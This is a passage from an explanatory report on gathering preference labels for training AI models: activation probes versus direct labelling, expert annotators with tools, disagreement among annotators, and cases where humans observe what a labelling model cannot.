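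On HH-RLHF, the probe matched 57% to 62% of the human labels. When asked to label the pairs directly, five models with up to 14 billion parameters all scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. The models' activations therefore contained information about people's preferences that their answers didn't reflect.

The paper claims that its policies are competitive with ones trained on 50 to 100 times as many human labels, but this depends heavily on the training method. With the most common method, training on labels from a probe that had learned from 500 human labels beat training directly on those 500 for four of five models. Direct training overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels for four of the five. This suggests that each human label used to train the probe is worth two to five used directly. Another language model judged most of these comparisons, although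 a small human evaluation pointed in the same direction.

### Where human judgement remains the reference

In expert fields, a developer can't assume that a person's label is correct just because a person gave it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of working with the same annotators:

| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
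| Also a model's notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, other tools and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 points |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and differences between the sets could alone shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. In the third condition, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. For a medical or legal task, the reference labels should come from an expert with time and tools, since someone who only reads the two answers may do little better than the labelling model.

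People also disagree on familiar tasks. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, three people ranked each set of responses, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7. With three people, this means the average correlation between two people's rankings was only 0.40 to 0.55. More careful checking can remove oversights, but not disagreements about values.

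When people disagree about values, the developer has to choose whose judgement counts, and a language model can't make that choice for the people affected. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset that records preferences along with each annotator's cultural background. Before a model was trained to follow instructions or human preferences, its average activations for preferred and rejected responses clearly differed. After that training, the difference was much smaller or absent. They concluded that models trained this way are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The evidence is indirect because it comes from activations rather than labels, but it is a good reason to collect labels from the group that the policy will serve.

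Human labels are also necessary when the record leaves out the behaviour that matters, but only if the people can observe more than the labeller. An annotator who reads the coffee robot's coordinates won't know that it startled someone by coming up from behind. The person it startled knows, and a colleague in the room might too. The developer has to ask them, or add a camera and show the footage to both the annotators and the labeller.
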